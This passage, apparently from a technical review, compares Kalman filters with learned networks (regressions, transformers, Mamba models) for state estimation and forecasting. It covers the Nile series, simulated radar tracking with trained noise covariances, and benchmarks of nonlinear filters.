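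Ghai and colleagues refit the regression after every new measurement and add up its excess squared error relative to the settled Kalman filter. With Gaussian noise, this total grows no faster than a power of log T over T steps, so the average excess per step goes to zero. The bound also grows as a power of the window length. Their analysis covers systems whose state drifts without limit, such as the Nile's level or a level with a slope. Earlier guarantees depended on the size of the largest observation, so they were weak for such systems.

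Kozdoba and colleagues update the weights with less computation, taking one small gradient step per measurement. On the first hundred values of a daily Dow Jones series, two weights updated this way forecast better than repeating the last value. The result depended on the step size, and when the series had a clear trend, steps that were too small left large errors at the start. A hundred values of one stock index are weak evidence of forecasting skill, but the experiment shows that the step size needs tuning even with only two weights.

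### Windows and structural breaks

A window also limits how long data from before a lasting change affect the forecast. The Nile's flow dropped in 1899. At the end of 1904, the six-year moving average included only flows from after the drop and was 826, close to the later average of 850. The filter's estimate was still 882, because flows up to 1898 still had 16 percent of the weight. During the transition, however, the moving average adjusted more slowly than the filter. At the end of 1901, it still included three flows from before the drop and was 973, compared with 955 for the filter.

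It seems natural to discard everything from before a break, but this is not always best. Pesaran and Timmermann analysed the choice in 2007. A few observations after the break give an unbiased but noisy estimate, and adding some older ones introduces bias while reducing the noise. In the simplest case, the level shifts once by δ, the noise has variance σ², and the forecaster averages m values from after the break with k values from before it. The squared error of the estimated level is then

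σ² / (m + k) + δ² k² / (m + k)²

If the shift is half a standard deviation of the noise and there are five new values, including three old ones in the average lowers its expected squared error from 0.20 σ² to 0.16 σ². The Nile's shift was about two standard deviations, and at that size even one old value makes the estimate worse.

The best window therefore depends on the date and size of the break, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same few observations. Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed methods that don't rely on a single estimate of the break, such as choosing the window based on recent forecast errors or averaging the forecasts from many windows. No fixed window is right in both quiet and changing periods, and this applies as much to a network with a fixed input length as to a moving average.

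### A trained network that recovers the state

A regression on a window produces forecasts but no estimate of the hidden state, such as a vehicle's speed. *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a neural network with two layers and no nonlinear functions between them recovers that estimate. The first layer multiplies the last L measurements and any known control inputs by a matrix to condense them into a few hidden numbers. The second layer multiplies those numbers by another matrix to forecast the next several measurements. Training reduces the squared forecast error on one long series, without any information about the state or the equations behind the series.

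The network learns the state because its middle layer is narrow. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, the filter's estimate summarises everything in the past that helps predict the future. If the state has four components, the best linear map from past to future therefore passes through four numbers. A network with four hidden numbers can match this map only by computing the same four quantities, up to a change of coordinates. Measurements alone cannot determine the coordinates, so the network might, for example, represent position and speed by their sum and difference.

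By the theorem, after a suitable change of coordinates, the squared distance between the hidden numbers and the filter's estimate falls in proportion to 1/T, apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the length of the training series. The window length has to be of order log T / (1 − ρ), where ρ is a bound on how fast the powers of A shrink. For the Nile, A is 0.733, so 1/(1 − ρ) is a little under 4. A system with a gain of 0.05 would need a window about five times as long. The window has to grow with log T because more data reduce the estimation error, and the remainder has to shrink with it.

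The proof assumes process noise in every component, random control inputs during training, and a state that does not grow explosively. It also assumes that training finds the best weights. Sattar and colleagues show that every local minimum of the training error is a global one, which makes that assumption plausible, but they leave open whether gradient descent always reaches one under their limits on the size of the weights.

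The method worked well in their simulations. They simulated systems with four state components and three measured outputs, and trained the network on 10,000 steps with a window of ten. After fitting the change of coordinates, they compared the hidden numbers with the filter's estimates on a new series of 1,000 steps. The R², the share of the variation in the filter's estimates that the hidden numbers reproduce, averaged 0.999 when the network forecast one step and 0.998 when it forecast five. It was about 0.995 on a simulated underwater vehicle with eight state components and 0.98 on an aircraft with ten, although one of the aircraft's components reached only about 0.82. The forecast error was less useful for finding the number of components. Four hidden numbers gave the lowest error and one gave a training error hundreds of times larger, but the error with seven or eight was almost the same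 as with four.

This generality makes the network larger. With a window of ten, it has 260 weights and must store the last ten measurements and control inputs, 50 numbers in all. The settled filter for the same system stores four numbers and has fewer than 50 parameters.

For a linear system, an analyst can also estimate F directly and put it into an ordinary filter. *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026) tests this on a point moving around a circle, with noisy measurements of both coordinates. Regression on the training series estimated the rotation accurately, and the filters that used the estimate nearly matched the optimal filter. Networks that learned the filtering step directly also came close, but did slightly worse. They had to learn from data the step that the other filters computed with Kalman's equations.

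### A transformer built to act as a filter

A transformer's attention weights depend nonlinearly on the data, while the steady-state Kalman filter is linear with fixed weights. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) shows that a transformer can still stay close to the filter over time, and gives explicit weights for one that does.

Goel and Bartlett's transformer takes the last several pairs of a state estimate and the measurement that followed it. From each pair i, it computes the estimate x̃(i) that one Kalman update would produce. It then averages these candidates, weighting x̃(i) in proportion to exp(−β ‖x̃(i) − x̃(t)‖²), where x̃(t) is the newest candidate, so candidates far from the newest one get almost no weight. Goel and Bartlett prove that, for any tolerance, a large enough β keeps the transformer's estimate within that tolerance of the filter's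 at all times. Errors do not build up, because each Kalman update shrinks the error left over from earlier steps.

The attention contributes very little here. When the window holds a single pair, the transformer is the Kalman filter. For the Nile, with ten pairs in the window and a tolerance of 10 units (about 1 percent of a typical flow), the proof requires a β of about 2.6. A candidate only two units from the newest then gets a weight about 30,000 times smaller than the newest one's, so the average is almost exactly the newest candidate, which is the result of one ordinary Kalman update.

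The construction also needs the matrices F and H and the gain in advance, and it is still recursive because it feeds the transformer its own past estimates. Goel and Bartlett study only what a transformer can represent, not what it would learn from data. Their result rules out one reason transformers might fail at filtering, but it gives a forecaster no reason to replace a filter whose matrices are already known.

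### One network for many unknown systems

A trained transformer could be more useful if it worked on systems it had never seen. In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, Balim, Du and colleagues (2023) trained one on 20,000 random linear systems, using a 50-step series from each. The network had the architecture of the language model GPT-2. At each step, it predicted the next measurement from all measurements so far. The researchers then froze its weights and tested it on 1,000 new systems generated by the same random procedure. The network could therefore adapt to a new system only by using the measurements in its input, which is called in-context learning.

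The benchmark was a Kalman filter given each test system's true matrices. That filter is optimal when the noise is Gaussian, so the transformer could at best match it. It did so after about 20 steps, which it needed to infer the system's behaviour from the data.

Part of this success came from the choice of test systems. The state had ten components, and the entries of F were random numbers between 0 and 1, rescaled so that the largest eigenvalue was 0.95. The eigenvalues measure how much of each independent pattern in the state survives a step. Random matrices of this size with only positive entries have one large eigenvalue and nine much smaller ones, typically under about 0.2 after rescaling. Nine of the patterns therefore mostly disappear within two or three steps, and the network has to follow essentially one slow pattern.

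When Balim and colleagues used triangular matrices instead, in which several components fade slowly, the transformer fell clearly behind the filter. These systems depended on the past for longer, so 50 steps contained less independent information about each one. Balim and colleagues suggest that longer inputs would help. A fitted regression has the same difficulty when the filter decays slowly.

The transformer's errors also grew relative to the filter's when Balim and colleagues tested it with a different noise variance from the one used in training, especially when the test noise was larger. This comparison favors the filter, because the filter received the new variances and the transformer did not. Still, a forecaster rarely knows in advance that the noise on a new series will match the training data.

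Akram and Vikalo (2024), in *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, varied how much information about the system the transformer received. Their networks had up to 32 layers and received at most 40 scalar measurements, each with the row of H that produced it. When the input also included F and both noise variances, the forecasts came close to the Kalman filter's as the series grew longer. Leaving out the noise variances made little difference. When they withheld F as well, the transformer approached the filter if the state had two components, but with eight it did no better than a crude regression that ignores how the state changes over time.

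This failure is unsurprising because the network had at most 40 measurements from which to infer the 64 entries of an eight-component F. A two-component F has only four entries. The training systems narrow the possibilities somewhat, but no method could identify an arbitrary eight-component F from so few measurements.

Akram and Vikalo also found that, on a mildly nonlinear system, small transformers gave forecasts similar to those of plain regression, and only larger ones came close to filters that use the system's equations. When the systems lost no energy from step to step, the training error did not fall until Akram and Vikalo introduced such systems gradually.

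Theory partly explains the role of model size. Cole, Lu and colleagues prove in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) that transformers whose depth grows logarithmically with the problem's size can achieve error bounds comparable to those of least squares on noisy linear systems. They also prove that, for a class of single-layer transformers with linear attention, some error remains however much data the model sees. One such layer can solve an ordinary regression with independent observations, but not one in which each observation depends on the last.

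### Changes of regime and correlated noise

Balim and colleagues also replaced the system with a new random one halfway through each test series. Both the transformer's error and the filter's jumped. The transformer's error took about 50 steps to return to its earlier level, compared with about 20 steps to adapt at the start of the series. The recovery was slower because measurements from the old system stayed in the input, and the network had to learn to discount them. As in the Nile example, a longer window provides more evidence while the system is stable but includes more misleading measurements after it changes.

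A model that carries a state forward can let old measurements fade. In *On the Generalization Properties of Selective State-Space Models for Filtering Tasks*, Tang, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) compared a Mamba-type network with 662,000 parameters to a GPT-2 transformer with 3.3 million. They trained both on 10,000 systems with five state components and tested them on another 10,000. In the standard test, the Kalman filter had the lowest error, and both networks settled after a short start-up period.

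When the system changed halfway through a test series, which neither network had seen in training, the Mamba-type network recovered faster than the transformer and reached a lower error. Tang and colleagues also trained both networks on 30-step series and tested them on 50-step series. The transformer's error rose clearly after step 30, while the Mamba-type network's stayed fairly stable. A likely reason is that GPT-2 learns a separate code for each position in its input, and training on 30 steps never adjusts the codes for later positions.

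Tang and colleagues prove that if one past disturbance changes, the effect on the Mamba-type network's later errors decays exponentially, whereas the bound for transformers falls only in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. Like the decay theorem for the Kalman filter, this result shows that a recursion can carry its state forward indefinitely without depending much on the distant past. It requires a stable network and stable systems, so it does not cover a drifting level like the Nile's.

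The networks' advantage over the Kalman filter in the switching tests is weak evidence about how filters perform in practice. Tang and colleagues kept the old matrices in the filter after the switch, so its error stayed high. An analyst would see the innovations grow and re-estimate the matrices or raise Q. A regression refitted to recent measurements would have been a more informative baseline, but they did not include one.

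The tests with correlated noise have a similar weakness. Balim and colleagues made each noise term a sum of five successive random shocks, and Tang and colleagues used fifteen. The networks learned this pattern in training and beat a Kalman filter that treated the noise as white. But a filter can handle such noise exactly if the analyst adds the recent shocks to the state, though this makes the state much larger. The networks' advantage was that no one had to specify the pattern. This is useful when the analyst doesn't know the structure of the noise, but it depends on having thousands of training series that share that structure.

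When a single input contains several series, a Kalman filter would need a separate state for each and a rule for deciding which to use. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes transformers trained on interleaved segments from different noise-free linear systems, each marked with a label. When a series resumed after an interruption, the network had to use the label to find the right earlier segment and then continue the forecast. The networks learned to continue a series that had already resumed much earlier in training than they learned to restart one from its label alone. Experiments that removed connections inside the network pointed to at least two separate mechanisms, and the one that continued a series made little use of the labels. A network can therefore have a low average forecast error because it follows each series well, even if it does not reliably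 resume the right one after a gap.

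## Radar tracking: an experiment reversed by tuning the Kalman filter

After a change of system, Tang and colleagues' Kalman filter lost to the networks because it still used the old matrices. A filter can also do poorly when its noise covariances are accurate. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2023) report in *Optimization or Architecture* that this misled them when they built a neural network to track radar targets. The network beat a Kalman filter at first, but the filter won after they trained its Q and R in the same way as the network's weights.

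### The radar problem and the network

A Doppler radar measures a target's distance, two angles that give its direction and, from the change in the echo's frequency, the speed at which it approaches or recedes. The state has three position and three velocity components, and the aim was to estimate the current position with the lowest MSE. The filter's F described motion at constant velocity, but the simulated targets alternated between turns and straight stretches, sometimes changing speed.

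The model kept the Kalman filter's predict and update steps but replaced some of their fixed numbers with network predictions. At each step, a long short-term memory network took in the latest measurement and state estimate and predicted an acceleration, a, and a process noise covariance, Q. A second network predicted the measurement noise covariance, R. The new predict step moved the position by an extra ½ a Δt², where Δt is the length of the step, and the rest of the filter stayed the same. Because the first network predicted an acceleration instead of a position, it had to learn only the departures from straight flight.

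On new simulated targets, the network had a lower error than the standard filter. Greenberg and colleagues then ran ablation tests, which remove parts of a system to see which ones matter, and noticed that they had trained the network to minimise the tracking error but had set the filter's Q and R by measuring the noise. This difference could also explain the network's lower error, for which the obvious explanation was that the network could follow turns that a constant-velocity model misses.

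### Two ways to set Q and R

Nobody has ever observed the true level of the Nile, so an analyst has to infer Q and R from the flows alone. Here the training data came from a simulation and included the true states. The standard method is then a direct calculation:

Q = covariance of x(t+1) − F x(t)

R = covariance of y(t) − H x(t)

If the filter's assumptions hold, these values also give the lowest MSE, so most engineers see no reason to look further.

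The alternative is to train Q and R like a network's weights, so that they minimise the total squared error over all training targets and time steps:

Σ ‖x̂(t|t) − x(t)‖²

Gradient descent adjusts Q and R after each batch of ten targets. For forecasting, the same procedure can score the prediction x̂(t|t−1) instead. One pass through 1,500 training targets was enough, and training several versions of the filter together took a few minutes on ordinary processors.

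Gradient descent can't adjust the entries of Q and R freely, because most changes would eventually produce an invalid covariance matrix. For example, if two quantities each have a variance of 1 and a gradient step sets their covariance to 2, the variance of their difference would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 2 = −2, which is impossible. The Cholesky decomposition avoids this by writing Q = L Lᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal and positive numbers on it. Every such L gives a valid covariance matrix, and every positive definite covariance matrix has such an L. Gradient descent adjusts the entries of L instead, and the diagonal ones are stored as logarithms to keep them positive.

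The radar filter has 21 of these parameters for Q and 10 for R. Training changes only their values, so the trained filter runs as fast as the standard one. Greenberg and colleagues call the trained filter the Optimized Kalman Filter. They knew of no earlier work that had combined the decomposition with gradient descent to tune a filter on recorded true states, though both methods already existed.

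### Why accurate covariances can be the wrong setting

A toy version of the radar problem shows how the two methods differ. All targets fly straight at constant speed, so F is correct and Q is zero. The position noise is independent in each coordinate, which is impossible for a real radar but matches the filter's assumptions. The only assumption that still fails concerns the speed measurement.

Let d be the direction from the radar to the target, as a vector of length 1, and u the target's velocity. The Doppler reading is

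D = d · u + v

where v is the sensor's noise. The direction d belongs in the last row of H, but the filter doesn't know it exactly. It has to use a direction d̃ calculated from the noisy position measurement. In terms of d̃, the reading is

D = d̃ · u + [ v − (d̃ − d) · u ]

The term in brackets is the effective noise the filter faces. Its variance is the sensor's variance plus the variance of (d̃ − d) · u, which grows with the square of the target's speed. For example, if a target 2,000 metres away crosses the line of sight at 200 metres per second, a sideways position error of 100 metres shifts the calculated direction by 0.05, and this alone makes the speed reading wrong by 10 metres per second. If the sensor has a typical error of 5 metres per second, most of the effective noise comes from the direction error.

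The standard method calculates R from the true states, using the true directions, so it captures the sensor's noise but misses the error from estimating those directions. The filter then gives far too much weight to the speed readings. Without any information about which assumption had failed, training raised the Doppler noise parameter about 13-fold relative to the position noise and cut the test MSE by 44 percent, from 152 to 84.

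Multiplying all of R by a safety factor, as engineers sometimes do, would not have helped here, because only the relative sizes of R's entries affect the estimates when Q is zero.

In the toy problem, an analyst who notices the error can fix it by hand. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor (2021) point out in *Noise Estimation Is Not Optimal*, the first version of this work, that calculating R with the measured directions instead of the true ones closes the gap. The same correction brought no significant improvement in their more realistic simulations, where several assumptions fail at once.

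Turns break a different assumption, that successive velocity changes are independent. Suppose a turn changes a target's sideways velocity by 1 metre per second at each of ten steps, for a total of 10. The standard method measures the size of the individual changes correctly, but ten independent changes of this size typically add up to only √10, or about 3.2. The filter therefore reacts too slowly during the turn, and a Q larger than the true one-step covariance would usually work better.

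Two further results support the view that the method has the wrong goal and does not merely estimate badly. In one test, Greenberg and colleagues gave a filter the radar's exact noise covariance in the radar's own coordinates (distance and angles), for targets flying straight at constant speed. With widely scattered targets, its MSE was 102.3, the same as with estimated noise, while training lowered it to 89.2. In the other test, the standard filter's error on turning targets rose as they added training data. More data bring the estimates closer to the true covariances, and when those are not the best settings, a rough estimate from a few targets may happen to be better. The trained filter had the lower error at every training set size they tried, down to 20 targets, although its lead was larger with more data.

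### Results across the radar simulations

Greenberg and colleagues compared the two methods on five sets of simulated targets, ranging from the toy problem to free motion with turns. On each set they tested the ordinary and extended Kalman filters, each with R expressed in either Cartesian coordinates or the radar's own. The table gives the test MSE for both filters with R in Cartesian coordinates.

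| Simulated targets | Kalman filter, noise estimated | Kalman filter, trained | Extended filter, noise estimated | Extended filter, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem | 151.7 | 84.2 | 92.8 | 79.4 |
| Constant speed, near the radar | 25.0 | 24.8 | 26.4 | 26.1 |
| Constant speed, widely scattered | 90.2 | 90.0 | 102.5 | 99.7 |
| Changing speed, no turns | 107.5 | 101.6 | 110.0 | 107.0 |
| Changing speed and turns | 125.9 | 118.8 | 135.8 | 121.9 |

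Training lowered the error in all 20 comparisons. On average, the error with estimated noise was about 20 percent higher than after training, or about 9 percent higher if the toy problem is excluded. For the ordinary filter in the table, training made almost no difference when targets flew at constant speed and a difference of about 6 percent when they turned or changed speed. The toy result is also less impressive given that the extended filter reached 92.8 without any training.

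Training also made the choice of filter matter much less. For turning targets, the four kinds had errors from 125.9 to 149.3 with estimated noise and from 117.9 to 121.9 after training. This is useful in practice because the best kind was hard to guess in advance. Although the radar's measurements are nonlinear, the extended filter with estimated noise did worse than the ordinary one on every set except the toy problem.

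The off-diagonal entries of Q and R, which analysts often set to zero to avoid invalid matrices, also mattered. A trained filter with those entries set to zero did as well as the full one when targets flew at constant speed. Its error was higher than the full filter's when targets turned (121.1 compared with 118.8) and when they changed speed without turning (106.1 compared with 101.6).

### The networks against the trained filter

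Greenberg and colleagues also tested two variants of their network, one that predicted only the acceleration and one that predicted the acceleration, Q, R and the measurement matrix H. On turning targets, which were like those in training, all three networks had errors between the trained filter's 118.8 and the standard filter's 125.9. The two filters differed by only about 6 percent, but a paper that compared the network only with the standard filter would have reported an improvement from a more expressive model.

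The ranking was less clear on targets that changed speed without turning. There the variant that predicted H had a lower MSE than the trained filter, while the other two networks again fell between the two filters. But on turning targets, that variant did poorly when accelerations were gentler than in training. In both tests it also assigned extremely low probabilities to the targets' true states, so its reported uncertainty was badly wrong. A system that follows many aircraft at once uses these probabilities to decide which detection belongs to which aircraft, so such a network could confuse targets even if its position estimates were good. Greenberg and colleagues note that training on the probabilities as well as the squared error might fix this.

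Learned models often fail when conditions change, and a trained filter could too, so Greenberg and colleagues tested on targets whose accelerations were about half or twice as large as in training. The trained filter again beat both the standard filter and the main network. They then fitted each filter on one of the five sets of targets and tested it on each of the others. The trained filter usually did better than the one with estimated noise, sometimes by a large margin, and in the few cases where it did worse, the difference was small.

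They conclude that the network's advantage came entirely from training and not at all from its architecture. The claim about training is well supported, since a trained linear filter did better still. The claim about architecture is harder to judge, because a network of this kind could in principle imitate the trained filter by always predicting zero acceleration and the same Q and R. It did worse, so either its training was inadequate or its design limited it. Greenberg and colleagues mention one restriction that may have contributed. For simplicity, the networks predicted only the diagonal entries of Q and R. The same restriction raised the trained filter's MSE on turning targets by 2.3 points, about a third of its lead over the standard filter.

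### Pedestrians and a simulated car

Because the radar data were simulated, Greenberg and colleagues also tested for the effect in real data. They used MOT20, a set of street videos in which people have marked the position and size of every pedestrian in every frame. The filter forecast each pedestrian's position in the next frame, assuming constant velocity and size. They trained on 1,117 paths from three videos and tested on 1,208 paths from a fourth. Training Q and R lowered the MSE by 18 percent, a larger reduction than the ordinary filter achieved in any radar simulation except the toy problem. This is their only test of forecasting, since the others score the estimate of the current position. The filter received the marked positions and never had to detect people or tell them apart, so the result does not show how well a complete video tracker would work.

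Another test simulated a car that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to find its position relative to a known landmark. Training on 1,400 drives lowered the MSE by 10 percent on 600 test drives. Greenberg and colleagues argue that the gap comes from converting the sensor's noise, which is independent from step to step in distance and angle, to ordinary coordinates. The converted noise points in similar directions at successive steps because the car's direction from the landmark changes slowly.

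They support this with a simplified problem in which all the noise, with variance r, lies along the line of sight. The standard method gives R = r/2 in each coordinate, but they derive a smaller optimal value. Their derivation mistakenly treats the size of the innovation as unrelated to the direction of the line of sight, although the innovation is larger along that line than across it. Correcting this gives r/2 as the best setting. Kalman's theorem gives the same answer. The noise at successive steps is dependent but uncorrelated, which is all the theorem requires for the filter to be the best linear estimator.

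The measured improvement of 10 percent does not depend on this derivation, but it needs another explanation, and the turns are a likely one. Training lowered R, which raises the Kalman gain, and a filter that reacts too slowly in turns needs a higher gain.

### Ten earlier comparisons

Greenberg and colleagues then examined ten published studies comparing a neural network with a Kalman filter or extended Kalman filter. In all ten, researchers trained the network to reduce its errors but did not do the same for the filter. Three studies estimated the filter's noise from data, including the one that introduced KalmanNet, a network that computes the Kalman gain. Three set Q and R by rules of thumb or a limited search, and three do not explain how they chose them. The tenth, a 2014 study of estimating battery charge, discusses the filter's sensitivity to its parameters. It proposes a network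 trained on the true charge but does not consider training the filter the same way.

These experiments therefore mix the effect of training with that of the architecture. The networks may still have helped, but Greenberg and colleagues did not rerun the comparisons with a trained filter. The criticism matters most where the reported improvement is small. If a network beats an untrained filter by 5 percent, training the filter could easily erase the lead, judging by the radar results. A network that cuts the error by a factor of five would probably keep most of its lead, since even in the toy problem training the ordinary filter cut the error by slightly less than half.

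Researchers still differ in how they treat the baseline. In *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026), the competing filters learned F from the same data as the networks. Tang and colleagues (2026) gave the filter the true matrices, which training could not improve while the filter's assumptions held. Those assumptions failed in their tests with correlated noise. Training the filter's Q and R on the correlated data would have shown how much of the networks' lead came from the filter's settings.

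### Limits of the method and the evidence

This kind of training requires recordings of the true states. They can come from a simulation, a more accurate sensor such as a satellite receiver, people who label videos, or controlled flights past a radar. No such recordings exist for most economic series or for the Nile. A forecaster can instead minimise the squared innovations, because the next measurement eventually arrives. For the local-level model, this determines only the ratio of Q to R, so the forecaster has to estimate their scale separately to get forecast intervals.

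A similar problem affects the uncertainty reported by a trained filter. After training, Q and R no longer describe the physical noise, and minimising squared error does not require the covariance P to be realistic. In the toy problem, training shrank the position variances in R to about a third of their true size, but Greenberg and colleagues found that rescaling R to restore them made no difference to the accuracy. On turning targets, however, the trained filter assigned higher probabilities to the true states than any other method they tested, so the problem does not always appear in practice. The 2021 version guarded against it by including these probabilities in the training objective along with the squared error.

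Training is also not guaranteed to find the best Q and R, because the error is not convex in the parameters and gradient descent may stop at a local minimum. This risk is probably smaller with 31 parameters than with a large network, and the consistent gains suggest that it did little harm here.

The evidence against the network is narrower than the evidence for training the filter. Greenberg and colleagues designed all three networks themselves and trained them on 1,500 simulated targets. They say they made an honest effort to design a good one, but a different architecture or a much larger training set might have beaten the trained filter. One of their own variants did beat it on targets that did not turn. They did not compare the trained filter with KalmanNet or any other published network.

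Greenberg and colleagues also left out a strong classical competitor. They write that a single simple motion model is hardly enough for any aerial target, and that trackers commonly switch between several, such as constant velocity, constant acceleration and a steady turn. The best-known version, the interacting multiple model filter, uses the probabilities of moving from one kind of motion to another. Such a filter models turns directly, whereas training Q and R only finds the best compromise between turns and straight flight. Without this comparison, the experiments don't show how close the trained filter came to the best performance that known equations of motion allow.

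## Nonlinear systems: learned filters against filters that know the equations

Greenberg and colleagues' radar filter assumed constant velocity because it had no equation for the targets' turns. In other problems engineers do know the equations of motion, but the equations are not linear. The drag on a falling object grows with the square of its speed, and a pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle. The model then becomes

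x(t+1) = f(x(t)) + w(t)

y(t) = h(x(t)) + v(t)

where f and h are functions instead of matrices. Kalman's equations carry the covariance forward with F and H, so they no longer apply directly. An exact filter would have to track the whole distribution of the state, which is rarely possible, so engineers use approximations. The alternative is a network trained on recordings of the system, which needs no equations.

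### Four approximate filters

Suppose the estimate of a hidden number is 2 with a variance of 1, the error is Gaussian, and the system squares the number at the next step. The squared number has a mean of 5 and a variance of 18. The mean is above 2² = 4 because squaring moves a value above 2 further from 4 than it moves a value equally far below 2.

The extended Kalman filter replaces f with its tangent at the current estimate. The slope here is 4, so the filter predicts a mean of 4 and a variance of 4² × 1 = 16. For a state with several components, it uses matrices of partial derivatives in place of F and H. The approximation is good if f and h are nearly straight across the range of likely values. The derivatives depend on the latest estimate, so the filter can't compute its gains in advance. Shlezinger and colleagues list the resulting delay at each step as a drawback.

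The unscented Kalman filter chooses a few points whose weighted mean and covariance match those of the state estimate, and passes each one through the full equations. In the example, the three points are 2, with a weight of 2/3, and 0.27 and 3.73, each with a weight of 1/6. Their squares are 4, 0.07 and 13.93, which have a weighted mean of 5 and a variance of 18, both exactly right. For a state with n components, the filter needs 2n + 1 points and no derivatives.

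The ensemble Kalman filter uses random samples instead of chosen points. With 50 samples, its mean in the example would typically be off by about 0.6, but the filter scales to very large states. A weather model with a million variables has a covariance matrix with a trillion entries, while the ensemble filter stores only the samples. It calculates the gain from their covariances and moves each sample toward the measurement. A small ensemble contains chance correlations, and its spread can shrink so far that the filter almost ignores new measurements.

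The particle filter also runs random samples, or particles, through the equations, but it weights each one by how well it predicts the measurement. If the instrument reads 1 with a noise variance of 1, two particles that predict readings of 1 and 3 get weights of 88 and 12 percent. The filter then draws a new set of particles, copying the heavy ones and dropping most of the light ones. This works for a distribution of any shape, including one with two separate peaks. But when the state has many components, a few particles soon hold nearly all the weight.

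### Six networks on five simulated systems

Liu, Walker and Jain (2026), in *Model-Free Neural Filtering*, compared these four filters with six neural networks on five simulated systems:

- **Ballistic re-entry:** an object falls through the atmosphere, and an instrument measures only its distance.
- **Bearings-only tracking:** a target moves at nearly constant velocity, and a fixed sensor measures only its direction.
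- **Lorenz 96:** a ring of interacting variables imitates the atmosphere. The system is chaotic, so small errors grow quickly.
- **Linked pendulum:** several rods hang from one another and swing together.
- **Planar quadrotor:** a drone moves in a vertical plane. The state has six components, and the three measurements are random mixtures of them.

The filters received the true equations and noise parameters, while the networks had only training data: 20,000 stretches of 100 steps, with the true state from the simulator at every step. The six networks, each with about 100,000 parameters, were two recurrent networks (GRU and LSTM), two transformers (a small GPT-2 and Filterformer), and two structured state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2). Liu and colleagues trained fifteen copies of each network per system and tested them on new trajectories of 500 steps, or 200 for the quadrotor. The table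 gives the median root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) for all four filters and four of the networks.

| System | Extended | Unscented | Ensemble | Particle | LSTM | GPT-2 | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic re-entry | 5.289 | 0.626 | 0.821 | 0.657 | 0.715 | 0.759 | 0.654 | 0.631 |
| Bearings-only tracking | 308.6 | 180.9 | diverged | 362.6 | 187.9 | 225.7 | 168.1 | 177.8 |
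| Lorenz 96 | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| Linked pendulum | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.086 | 0.356 | 0.233 | 0.093 | 0.092 |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.287 | 8.042 | 9.960 | 128.0 | 11.44 | 16.42 | 7.395 | 5.702 |

On Lorenz 96, Mamba's error was only about 8 percent above the unscented filter's, and on the pendulum, Mamba-2's was 15 percent above the extended filter's. These are good results for networks that weren't given the equations. The other networks did much worse on both systems. Liu and colleagues suggest, as an interpretation and not a proof, that Mamba and Mamba-2 did well because they carry a state forward recursively, as the filter does. The LSTM also does this, yet its error on the pendulum was almost four times Mamba-2's, so recursion alone can't be the reason.

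On the re-entry task, the unscented Kalman filter did slightly better than Mamba-2, while the extended Kalman filter's error was eight times Mamba-2's. Both filters used the same equations, so the extended filter's larger error came from linearising them.

Mamba's 7 percent lead in RMSE over the unscented filter in bearings-only tracking is also not clear-cut, because the unscented filter had lower mean absolute error (73.4 against 82.4) and median error (2.75 against 2.98). Mamba's lead therefore comes from making fewer very large errors. A fixed sensor would measure the same directions if a target were twice as far away and moving twice as fast, so the measurements give almost no information about distance. A good estimate depends on knowing which distances are common, which the networks could learn from 20,000 examples. Liu and colleagues list the equations and noise parameters as information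 the filters had, but not the distribution of starting positions.

The gap was largest on the quadrotor, where Mamba-2's error was about 20 times the extended filter's. The simulated drone has no stabilising control, so it falls, and its speed and position keep growing. The equations hold at any speed, but a network has to learn what happens at extreme values from the few examples that reach them. Mamba-2's error was ten times as large in the last quarter of the test as in the first, which fits this explanation. But the unscented filter also lost accuracy over time, despite having the correct equations, and its RMSE was 28 times the extended filter's.

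### Excluded trajectories

These figures leave out some of the test trajectories. For each method, Liu and colleagues dropped those whose log MSE was extremely far from the median, to keep a few catastrophic failures from dominating the averages. They report the full results in an appendix.

The exclusions change the ranking on the quadrotor, where rare failures probably matter most. The rule removed about 0.2 percent of Mamba-2's trajectories, or roughly 16 in 8,000, and with those included its RMSE is 30.7 instead of 5.7. The unscented filter had no trajectories excluded, so its RMSE stays at 8.0 and it moves from behind Mamba-2 to well ahead. The extended filter's error barely changes, and its lead over Mamba-2 grows from 20-fold to more than 100-fold.

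The particle filter benefited even more on the pendulum, where the rule removed 27 percent of its trajectories and cut its RMSE from 4.68 to 0.086. On the quadrotor, the exclusions raised its error from 114.5 to 128.0. This can happen because the rule also removes trajectories on which a method did unusually well.

### Training data and speed

Liu and colleagues also trained the networks on less data. Mamba-2's median error across the five systems, measured relative to each system's scale, rose from 0.175 with the full data to 0.292 with one-twentieth of it, about 1,000 stretches of 100 steps. Its lead over the GRU nearly disappeared (0.292 against 0.307). With the full data the median was the quadrotor's error, so the medians don't show how much the error grew on the other systems. The filters need no training data if the equations are known.

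The networks were much faster in the speed test. On a graphics processor, Mamba processed about 1.4 million steps per second and Mamba-2 about 400,000. The extended filter ran faster on an ordinary processor than on the graphics processor, but still managed only about 2,900. The gap is probably smaller in real use, because a filter on a drone gets one measurement at a time. Mamba took under one microsecond per step, which suggests that it received whole series at once, since a graphics processor usually needs several microseconds just to start a calculation. The filter code also appears to have been slow. One step of the extended filter for the quadrotor took 220 microseconds, although it needs roughly a thousand multiplications, which compiled code can do in about a microsecond.

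### What unequal information means for the comparison

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filters and the networks had different information. The filters had the equations, while the networks were trained on the true state at two million time steps. Generating those states in a simulation requires the equations, so anyone who could train these networks could also have run the filters. In practice, an engineer may have recordings of the true states but not the equations. The results show that lacking the equations in that case reduces accuracy a little on Lorenz 96 and the pendulum and a great deal on the quadrotor.

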